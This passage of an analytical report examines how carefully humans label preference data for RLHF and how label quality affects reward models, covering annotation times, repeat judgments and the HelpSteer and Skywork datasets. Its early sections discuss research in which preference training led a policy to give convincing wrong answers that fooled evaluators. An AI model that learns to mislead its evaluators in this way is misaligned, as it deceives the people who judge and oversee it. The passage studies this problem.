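A vote among many evaluators would have caught nearly every wrong answer before training and approved nearly every one after it. This assumes all wrong answers are equally convincing, but in practice some will fool far more people than others.

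Spreading the labels over new pairs doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help with a shared preference for length. The effective-number formula doesn't reflect this because it squares 1 − 2*e*, which gives labels that are wrong 60% of the time the same value as labels that are wrong 40% of the time.

Voting may have hidden some of the errors in the study by Hosking and colleagues. The workers' figures apparently combine four people's answers by majority, with a tie counting as half an error. If each worker had independently noticed 18% of the factual errors in the assertive responses, the combined figure would have been only about 9%, which is close to the study's result. But 55% of the errors would have been noticed by at least one of the four. A developer looking for factual errors should therefore examine every response that anyone flags, even though some flags will be false alarms.

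### A dispute about the training

In their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment by Wen and colleagues. They found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. The program had also cut off around a third of the coding problems.

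The researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment, but this time it rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary preference training produces misleading models. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. Hurried evaluators do work with limited information, but a developer would not normally hide the story from the policy as well.

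The critique weakens the findings about evaluators much less. The flaws affected how the policy learned to write persuasive wrong answers, but the evaluators could read the whole passage and still accepted about two thirds of those answers. Even before the training, they had accepted more than 40% of wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the wrong answers of their more accurate policy. They also agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in released products, though because of feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

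### Whether more time would have helped

More time would probably have prevented many of the errors on the reading task. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people who read the passage carefully can evidently answer the questions.

Extra time is less certain to help evaluators judge programs. The coding problems came with 34 tests on average. An evaluator who can't think of the unusual input that breaks a program may spend another ten minutes writing more easy tests, while running a good set of tests would take seconds. Similarly, someone who doesn't know a fact won't learn it by rereading the answer, but might by using a search engine.

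The specialized reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and its policy still misled evaluators. That doesn't establish that time is unimportant. According to Chandna and colleagues, those people didn't have the whole story either, and they relied on aids such as quotations that a program had checked against the text. The reward model had neither the story nor the aids, so it couldn't have learned to check an argument however carefully people had judged the examples.

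A few experiments have varied the time people get, with mixed results:

- *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) raised judges' time limit to 90 seconds and then, for half of the questions, to 120. The first increase hardly improved accuracy. The longer limit helped most when judges had only the passage, and less when they also had arguments for the answers. Even two minutes is far too short to read a long passage, though.
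- In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people who saw an AI's advice before deciding took 39 seconds under time pressure and 48 without it. Their accuracy was 72% and 74%, and their measured overreliance on the AI was 56% and 51%. These differences are small compared with the margins of error.
- *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time were better at judging relevance, trustworthiness and stance. On trustworthiness, however, those with enough time and no language model still scored only 44.3%, and those who could use one throughout scored 34.0%.

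One possible explanation for these results is that extra time helps only when it lets people check in a different way, for example by reading the source instead of judging the argument. If so, ten more seconds on the same argument would change little. The tasks differed too much to confirm this, and none involved preference labels.

No published experiment appears to have given annotators different amounts of time, trained a reward model on each set of labels, and compared the results. It also appears that no one has repeated the human study by Wen and colleagues with a current model. Recent papers mostly treat the effect of haste as plausible or already established. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites psychological research on time pressure and proposes giving less weight to labels from annotators who are probably biased. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine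 Preferences* (2026) recommends reviewing unusually fast labels and avoiding pay schemes that penalize deliberation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that tired annotators may fall back on choosing the longer answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also treats distortion from an annotator's changing state as possible.

A developer could run a cheaper test without training a model. One group of annotators would judge a few hundred pairs at the usual speed, and a similar group would judge the same pairs with plenty of time and access to sources. If the quick labels were wrong only at random, the two groups' majorities would nearly always agree. If the slower group often overturned large majorities in the quick group, usually in favor of the shorter or less confident answer, buying more quick labels would reinforce the mistake.

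## Annotation times and whether judgments hold up when repeated

Anyone comparing quick and slow labels has to decide how long annotators should spend on a slow one. Several recent studies timed their annotators, and one asked some of its annotators to judge the same pairs again three days later. The results also help separate random mistakes from differences in taste, which extra time won't remove.

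### How long a judgment takes

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared long answers to difficult questions about a document, such as a news article. They also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked boxes to explain why. A plain comparison took 419 seconds and the full procedure took 455, only 9% longer.

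Annotators made about ten highlights and ticked about 40 boxes per pair, but this added only the extra 36 seconds. They presumably did much of the marking while reading and weighing the answers, which they would have done anyway.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaJudge*, found that explanations could take far more time. They had 32 professional annotators judge which of two replies in a short conversation was more helpful or more harmless. Afterwards, each annotator watched a replay of their own mouse movements and explained the decision aloud.

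| Task and type of explanation | Judgment alone | Added by explaining | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about documents, highlights and boxes | 419 seconds | 36 seconds | 9% |
| Harmlessness of short replies, spoken | 56 seconds | 309 seconds | 549% |
| Helpfulness of short replies, spoken | 57 seconds | 275 seconds | 480% |

Reading time accounts for part of the difference. The same 36 seconds of highlighting would have added 63% to a 57-second judgment. The format matters too, because the spoken explanations took about eight times as long as the highlighting.

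The highlights seem to have been worth the small extra effort. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the disliked passages, then trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. Human judges rated the resulting model 169 Elo points above one trained on the plain comparisons, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time, with a margin of error from about 51% to 81%. The researchers also calculate that their procedure is more than nine times as fast per training pair, because two answers yield about ten pairs instead of one. They warn against simply counting pairs, and their results support this. When the model was trained on only as many rewritten pairs as the other methods had, its rating fell just 14 points, so most of the advantage came from the kind of pair rather than the number.

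The spoken explanations are harder to justify. Annotators gave them after choosing, so explaining could not correct the label. He and colleagues used the explanations to help a language model predict the same person's other judgments. Adding them to the examples raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. More labels might not have produced the same gain, since eight examples worked barely better than four. But each explained label took about six times as long as a plain one, and the method as a whole did not clearly beat a rule that always guessed the person's most common answer.

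### Fast annotators and careful ones

People also work at very different speeds on the same task. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories and answered six questions about each pair. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The fastest student would have had to read about 500 words a minute, even without spending any time on the questions.

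The researchers kept this person's answers, noting that the annotator was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Removing the annotator changed the overall results by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as removing some of the slower annotators did.

That last check is a weak test of quality, because someone clicking at random would pass it. Each comparison paired a story from a newer "reasoning" model with one from an older or simpler model, and the students preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time. A random clicker would have chosen it about half the time, and removing that person would have changed the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

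There is better evidence that the fastest reader was responding to the stories. In one set of 20 pairs, this person judged the same model's story more empathetic 17 times, even though the stories appeared in random order, and guessing would rarely produce that result. This doesn't prove careful reading, because a skimmer who liked short sentences might make similar choices, and the students in general tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences. Without correct answers, nobody can say whether the slower readers judged better.

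Recorded times can also leave out careful work. He and colleagues removed pauses of more than 30 seconds, which they treated as breaks. This would have removed 40 seconds that an annotator spent reading without touching the mouse. A minimum time per label can instead count idle time as work, since an annotator can meet it by leaving the page open.

### Response time as a sign of preference strength

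Even if speed is a poor measure of care, it may reveal how strongly someone prefers an answer. Psychologists often describe choices with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person's leaning drifts toward the better option while wobbling at random, and the person chooses once it reaches a threshold on either side. The resulting choice probabilities have the same form as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the score gap is *d*, the average decision time, as a share of the time for a tie, is

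$$\frac{2}{d}\tanh\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better answer | Decision time compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

Annotators nearly always choose the better answer whether the quality gap is 4 or 6, so their choices barely help distinguish the two gaps. They take about a third less time to decide when the gap is 6, so response times could in principle provide information that a single label lacks.

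Reading time hides much of this signal. If a close decision takes ten seconds and a clear one takes five, the difference is tiny next to 419 seconds of reading and comparing, and much smaller than the differences between readers in the story study. A developer would at least have to compare each annotator's times with their usual pace and allow for the length of the answers.

A quick choice can also mean that the annotator didn't read the answers. Giving extra weight to fast labels would then reward shortcuts such as picking the longest text, which sped up some of OpenAI's annotators in 2019.

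In a related test, He and colleagues gave their language model a record of each annotator's clicks, scrolling and pauses. Accuracy fell from 48.9% to 45.7% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 49.2% on helpfulness. They suggest that simpler summaries, such as the total time spent on each answer, might work better. They tested predictions of which answer people chose, so their result does not rule out using time to estimate how strong a preference is. Developers can also ask annotators how strong their preference is, which takes one click.

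### The same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence that such self-reports are informative. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal information about them. They could say that either answer was much better or slightly better, or that the two were about the same.

Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better (34 of 46) and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better (17 of 29).

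The samples are small, so the margin of error on the overall figure is about 11 points either way, and probably more because only ten people made all the choices. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance, though it is in the expected direction. Guessing would score below 50% if participants sometimes switched to "about the same", so 58.6% may be further above the guessing rate than it looks.

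If each person has a settled preference and departs from it independently on each occasion, 68% agreement means that a single answer matches the settled preference 80% of the time. The match rate is 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. By the effective-number formula, a label is worth about 0.48 of an error-free one when the preference is strong and about 0.17 when it is slight.

Because slight preferences had low consistency, the researchers kept only the 291 strong ones. That makes sense for a test set, but it may have hurt training, as dropping low-confidence labels did for OpenAI in 2020. On these figures, the strong labels are equivalent to about 139 error-free ones. Adding the 382 slight labels would raise that to about 205 if training gave them suitably less weight, or about 192 if it weighted all labels equally.

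The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted strong preferences 72.8% of the time, nearly as often as people repeated them. A model that always predicted people's settled preferences would do better, at about 85%. It would miss only when the recorded answer was a slip, whereas when people repeat a judgment, either answer may be a slip. He and colleagues describe repeat judgments as a way to find the ceiling on a model's accuracy, which is true only if the developer corrects for this difference.

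### Opinions that may not exist

People can only repeat a preference if they had one. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotators don't have one. They draw on survey research dating to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. Many apparently had no opinion when they answered.

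Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which carry no information about what a person values, to genuine preferences. Preferences that people construct on the spot, from whatever seems important at that moment, fall in the middle. Measurement errors, such as misunderstanding the task, are a separate category.

To tell genuine preferences from other responses, the researchers propose repeating the question later, rewording the item, swapping the order of the answers, or asking about related items. A person with a genuine preference should respond much the same way each time.

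They applied the first of these checks to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted the cases by hand.

| Category | Share of the 44 cases | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 57% | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
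| Opinion formed on the spot | 32% | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Misread task | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled opinion | 2% | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The categories depend heavily on the researchers' own judgment. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, into the first category because they could not think of any reasonable preference about them. The scores do little to separate the two largest categories, which had average changes of 36.5 and 33.1 points. Some people may also have changed how they used the scale. Someone could give a greeting 50 one time because it is ordinary and 100 another time because nothing is wrong with it, without changing their mind. Comparing two greetings directly would avoid that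 problem, though the person might still have no preference.

The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM should also be interpreted cautiously. Ghafouri and colleagues counted 136 conflicting scores among 683 pairs of similar items, or about 20%. In more than half of these conflicts, the prompt was the same but the chatbot's answers differed, so the person may have had a good reason to score them differently.

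The researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, to test whether wording affects ratings. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. But the rewording also lowered the group's average rating from about 80 to 65. Many people may have given the reworded version a lower rating because "maximize reactor power output" sounded less dangerous than "rapidly increase reactivity", not because they had changed their minds about the same request.

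A basic version of these checks adds little work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to identify annotators who answer almost at random, but not to rank the others by consistency. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true consistency is 70% will often score between 60% and 80%.

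### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If the filter removed people without real opinions, the new verdicts should be more valid. However, this analysis did not use repeated ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 0 counts as consistent, while a ratio near 1 means the ratings were no more consistent within themes than in random groups. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so varied ratings may not mean that a person was inconsistent.

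Suppose two annotators each rate five violent prompts and five harmless ones, and would give exactly the same ratings if asked again. Both rate the harmless prompts 0. One rates the violent prompts 95, 95, 100, 100 and 100. The other distinguishes between mild and severe violence and rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The ratio is about 0.003 for the first annotator and 0.7 for the second, so the second looks much less consistent even though both are equally consistent.

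The stricter annotator in this example also has the higher average rating, which may explain much of the paper's evidence that inconsistency is "directionally biased". In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable judgments lean toward permissiveness, but the same pattern could appear if lenient people made finer distinctions.

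To test majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt from the whole group, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half. Compared with the whole group, the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts and the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure of 18.6% could be all 28 changes out of about 150 prompts, or the 17 changes out of about 91. If the simulation covered about 150 prompts, the published figure combines both comparisons, and removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

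Some verdicts would flip no matter which half the researchers removed, because five votes can easily go either way on a close case. Removing random halves for comparison would have shown how many flips to expect, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report doing this.

The filter kept the stricter raters, but there is no evidence yet that it made the labels more valid. To show that, researchers would need to ask people again and find that those who passed the filter gave steadier answers, or train reward models on both sets of labels and test them on new judgments. The researchers leave the effect on reward models open, and OpenAI saw no benefit in 2020 from removing the annotators who agreed with its researchers least. A developer might still want stricter safety labels, but asking for them in the instructions would be more honest than removing lenient people for being inconsistent.

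### Disagreements that care cannot remove

Asking an annotator the same question again can't reveal whether other annotators interpret it differently. One may think "helpful" means informative, while another thinks it means emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that each could answer consistently and still disagree with the other. More time per label would only help each person apply their own definition more accurately. Clearer instructions could resolve the disagreement, and a developer only has to write them once.

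Other disagreements come from taste. In the story study, two readers disagreed about a pair of stories in which a god rewards a faithful worshiper. One preferred the first because it was "straightforward in depicting the stages of life", while the other thought the second had deeper characterization. Neither had obviously missed anything. Across all the questions, pairs of readers agreed only 53.8% of the time, although all seven readers said they were confident in their ratings. They could agree when the difference was clear enough. For example, all seven preferred the same story about a robot that had killed someone.

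The researchers note that the low agreement could reflect taste, a rating guide that doesn't separate similar stories, or noise. Asking the same readers again would help to tell these apart. Let $a_b$ be the agreement rate between two people and $a_w$ the rate at which each person repeats their own choice. If people depart from their settled preferences independently and equally often, the share *s* of pairs on which those settled preferences match is given by

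$$2s - 1 = \frac{2a_b - 1}{2a_w - 1}$$

If the story readers repeated their own choices only 53.8% of the time, *s* would be 100%, meaning that they all had the same underlying preferences and their disagreement was noise that more care might remove. If they repeated their choices 90% of the time, *s* would be about 55%, and perfect care would raise agreement by only about one point. A developer who sees 54% agreement needs some repeat judgments to tell which case applies.

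Some apparent disagreement comes from making people choose when they have no preference. He and colleagues allowed a neutral answer, and annotators used it for 43.9% of harmlessness judgments and 31.1% of helpfulness judgments. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral on one tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). The story study had no neutral option, so its readers had to choose even when they liked both stories equally. Adding a neutral option takes almost no effort and keeps some of those arbitrary choices out of the training data.

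Recording how annotators split is also useful, because a reward model that learns only the majority's choice can't tell whether anyone disagreed. Ghafouri and colleagues cite *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) on this problem. On a question of taste, a second annotator's different answer may correctly report what that person likes, in which case paying someone to overrule it would make the data less accurate.

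## Small checked datasets against large unchecked ones

If careful labels are worth their price, a small dataset of them should sometimes beat a much larger dataset of quick ones. Many preference datasets are public, so researchers can train the same kind of reward model on each and compare the results. Shen and colleagues did this with the four datasets from their flipped-label experiments and report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave a better reward model than 140,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

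They used RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, one better than the other. A reward model is right when it gives the better answer the higher score. The prompts cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and the overall score is the average of the scores on these four categories.

### Subject matter and answer source

SafeRLHF, the safety dataset, gave the best results on RewardBench's safety prompts at every dataset size. HH-RLHF was best on reasoning and UltraFeedback on ordinary chat. The claim about 10,000 and 140,000 examples therefore probably refers to safety. If so, it mostly means that developers should train safety reward models on safety comparisons, and it has little to do with how carefully people labeled them.

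Adding more examples from the same dataset often left the RewardBench scores unchanged and sometimes lowered them, even though the reward models kept getting more accurate on held-out examples from that dataset. For SafeRLHF, each doubling of the training examples added between 2.4% and 4.7% to held-out accuracy.

The source of the answers may matter too. In HH-RLHF, both answers came from a single family of language models and are often alike, which makes them harder to judge and perhaps less informative. To test this, Shen and colleagues compared reward models trained only on pairs whose answers differed clearly in content with ones trained on the same number of random pairs. The smallest reward model often did better with the dissimilar pairs, but the choice of pairs made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. This doesn't rule out the source of the answers as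 an explanation, since two answers can be nearly identical except for one wrong number.

None of the public datasets offers the same pairs labeled once quickly and once carefully.

### HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a small, heavily checked dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. The dataset has 10,681 prompts, mostly ones ChatGPT users had shared online, with two answers to each. About 1,000 American annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers could turn these ratings into preference labels by choosing the answer rated more helpful, but nearly 30% of the training pairs were ties.

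At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. NVIDIA clarified its guidelines as confusing cases came up, and at least two people reviewed every annotation. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, removed the work of those who rarely agreed with others. About half of all annotations were left out of the dataset. The screening largely followed that of the first HelpSteer, a 2023 dataset. Annotators on that project took a training course and had to pass trial assignments, according to Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

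Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 during the project and reached 0.79 in the final dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines probably helped, but part of the rise comes from filtering. When five people had rated an answer, the researchers kept the three closest ratings, and at the end they dropped pairs on which the remaining raters differed by more than two points. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping those three would give perfect agreement. Such a filter may also drop the rating of the only person who noticed a factual error.

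Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on HelpSteer2 and three other datasets. Volunteers collected the Open Assistant data. The last column covers older test sets, which the overall score leaves out.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 |
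| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| First HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 67.7 |

HelpSteer2 beat HH-RLHF by 15 points with less than a tenth as many pairs. But HH-RLHF did better on ordinary chat and on the older test sets, where HelpSteer2 came last. Wang and colleagues reasonably suspect that many of the reward models ahead of theirs on the older sets had trained on data that matched those sets. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which test a developer trusts.

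The first HelpSteer is the most useful comparison, because its annotators rated the same five qualities but only one person rated each answer. The reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored almost 23 points higher. The extra annotators may not explain the whole gain, because NVIDIA also changed the prompts and used stronger and more varied models to write the answers, which became three times as long. The researchers credit part of HelpSteer2's success to its ratings, since five numbers per answer carry more information than a choice between two. They also trained all four reward models with the same settings, which they had apparently tuned for HelpSteer2.

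### HelpSteer3

For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons and hired specialists for most of them. Annotators who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed work experience as software engineers, and those who judged responses in languages other than English had to be fluent. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five annotators compared each pair on a six-point scale with no middle option and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. NVIDIA encouraged them to check facts online but banned them from using language models.

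The researchers again kept the three closest judgments and dropped pairs with large disagreements, so the very high agreement (0.89) has the same problem as before. They tested the reward models on RM-Bench, where some wrong answers differ from the right one by a single word, and JudgeBench, which has right and wrong answers to hard questions. The counts in the table include ties, which the researchers left out of HelpSteer3's training data.

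| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2, with preference labels | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Preference | about 80,000 | 73.6 | 64.9 |

Skywork-Preference combines selected public datasets with human and AI labels. The much smaller HelpSteer2 scored 3.7 points higher on both tests. Careful labeling may explain the difference, but the mix of subjects can matter as much as how the researchers checked the labels. Adding the multilingual comparisons to the English ones lowered the JudgeBench score by 4.8 points, although annotators had followed much the same procedure for both.

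The reward model trained on the English parts also learned to prefer longer answers, despite the specialists and repeated labels. It chose the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the reward model trained on the multilingual part, accuracy dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Wang and colleagues used different vendors and prompts for the English and multilingual data, so it is hard to say whether the annotators caused the difference.

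NVIDIA told annotators comparing code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, barely better than guessing, because those questions test only correctness. A developer who wants readable code might still prefer these labels.

### Checking 40 million public pairs

Both HelpSteer datasets rely on several people judging each pair. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI instead had a few people carefully check a small sample and used AI to extend their judgments to a much larger collection. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

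For each pair in the sample, a language model first recorded the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain, and wrote a short labeling guideline. A human annotator then judged the pair. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and had an AI system run any code. They could ask language models for help but not leave the decision to them. If they couldn't tell which answer was better, they discarded the pair.

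Liu and colleagues used the human labels to find the reward model's weak spots. Whenever the reward model disagreed with a human label, the program looked up eight similar pairs that nobody had checked. When the model agreed and gave the human's choice a probability of *p*, the program looked up 8(1 − *p*) similar pairs, rounded up. A probability of 60% therefore led to four new pairs, and 95% led to one. Several language models labeled these pairs, using similar human-labeled examples as a guide. The researchers trained the reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and repeated the cycle eight times.

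They trained another reward model on only the human-verified labels to help filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with that reward model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier cycles.

Far fewer people were involved than in HelpSteer3. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of them authors of the paper, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, the labels would have cost between about $8,000 and $82,000.

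### What the checking added

Liu and colleagues also tested how much each part of the human procedure contributed. The same annotators labeled three sets of pairs from the first cycle. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also saw the AI-written description and guideline. For the third, they followed the full procedure, with search engines and language models. The researchers added each set to the original training data and averaged the resulting reward model's scores on several tests.

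| Human labeling procedure | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| With description and guideline | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full procedure with tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

This is one of the few experiments that varied how carefully people labeled and then measured the effect on a reward model. It suggests that labelers' unaided opinions are worth little and that the tools they use matter most. This result fits the experiments with time limits, since a search engine gives people a new way to check an answer.

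The smaller gains could be chance. Each procedure used different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 is within that range, and the further 0.7 from the guidelines is barely outside it. The 2.1 points from the tools are harder to attribute to chance, but that estimate isn't precise, since the total gain from human checking was 2.3 points rather than 3.2 in a separate test of the same cycle.

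The experiment also can't separate the effect of human care from that of AI assistance. Language models wrote the guidelines and, in the full procedure, also helped with the judging. Liu and colleagues give some idea of the models' contribution by comparing several labeling methods with the human-verified labels.

| Labeling method | Agreement, objective questions | Agreement, subjective questions |
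|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| Human without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human checking | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human checking and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

If the verified labels are correct and mistakes are random, the effective-number formula makes a label from AI with human checking worth about 1.4 unaided human labels on objective questions and about 1.1 on subjective ones. The difference makes sense, because people can look up a date but not whether a poem is moving. However, the verified labels came from people who used AI tools, so the comparison favors methods that also use AI tools.

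For a developer with a fixed budget, the most important missing information is how long each of the three procedures took. Liu and colleagues give only a range for all labels, from ten seconds to five minutes. In the most extreme case, with ten seconds for every unaided judgment and five minutes for every fully checked one, the same hours would produce 30 times as many unaided labels. The extra labels might have added more than 3.2 points, or they might have repeated the same mistakes. The experiment shows that checked labels were better for a given set of pairs, but it doesn't show whether they were better for a given number of hours.

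### More data without checking

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues compared checked and unchecked data as the collection grew. They used an earlier version with 16 million pairs and trained a new reward model after each of the eight cycles.

| Training data | Score at the start | Score after eight cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unchecked | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI without human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
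| Filtered with human labels and AI | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million unchecked pairs then brought almost no improvement. Random errors can't easily explain this. Even if 40% of those labels were flipped at random, they would be worth 480,000 error-free labels under the effective-number formula, which should have helped. More likely, many of the labels shared the same mistakes, or the pairs covered subjects that the tests did not.

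The experiment compares human-guided checking with unchecked AI labels that were free to download. Liu and colleagues had put all the pairs with human labels into the earlier cycles, so the extra 12 million pairs had only automatic labels. Language models had also written at least part of the text in over 99% of the whole collection. The result therefore doesn't show that quick human labels are worse, because the experiment didn't compare an hour of careful human work with an hour of quick human work.

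Reversing labels worked well here because the human labels made the filter accurate. People who checked samples of the reversed pairs agreed with the reversal 92% of the time. When two older reward models were the filter instead, people agreed only 60% of the time, below the roughly 64% at which reversing became worthwhile in the earlier example. Without human guidance, reversing rejected labels hardly changed the final score (74.5 compared with 74.2).

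Liu and colleagues summarize their results as quality beating volume. They point out that their 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on just 290,000 of the 16 million pairs, outperformed the best earlier one, which had 70 billion parameters. But a developer can't get the same result by collecting any 290,000 pairs, because the filter that selected these depended on nine months of human labeling and on far more data.

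They also trained a reward model on each of dozens of public datasets and averaged each model's scores over seven tests. Neither human checking nor size guaranteed a good result. HelpSteer2, which had done so well on RewardBench in 2024, scored 63.6. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled without human annotators, scored 68.8, and HelpSteer3 scored 68.2. All the datasets combined scored 68.9, slightly below the best single dataset's 69.4.

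The match between training data and test mattered again. A collection of 100,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, scored slightly lower on average than one of 55,000 (61.7 compared with 62.5). But the larger collection scored highest of any dataset on the one test built from Chatbot Arena votes.

### What a RewardBench score predicts

RewardBench was the standard test when much of this work came out, but it has several weaknesses. Wang and colleagues point out that in some math questions the right answer puts its final result in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading, so a reward model can choose correctly from the layout. GPT-4 decided which answer was better in some of the harder chat questions, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. The best reward models also score above 95%, so it is hard to tell them apart.

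A high score doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Liu and colleagues used four reward models to train policies from two starting models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The last two columns show each policy's average result on four tests of its answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven reward-model tests | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
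| Earlier Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion parameters | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model and the new 4-billion-parameter one have almost the same score on RewardBench, but one left the Llama policy worse than it started and the other improved it by 5 points. The four reward models' average scores across seven tests put them in the same order as the policies they produced. Four reward models from one company are too few to establish a rule, but a developer would be wise to use more than one test.

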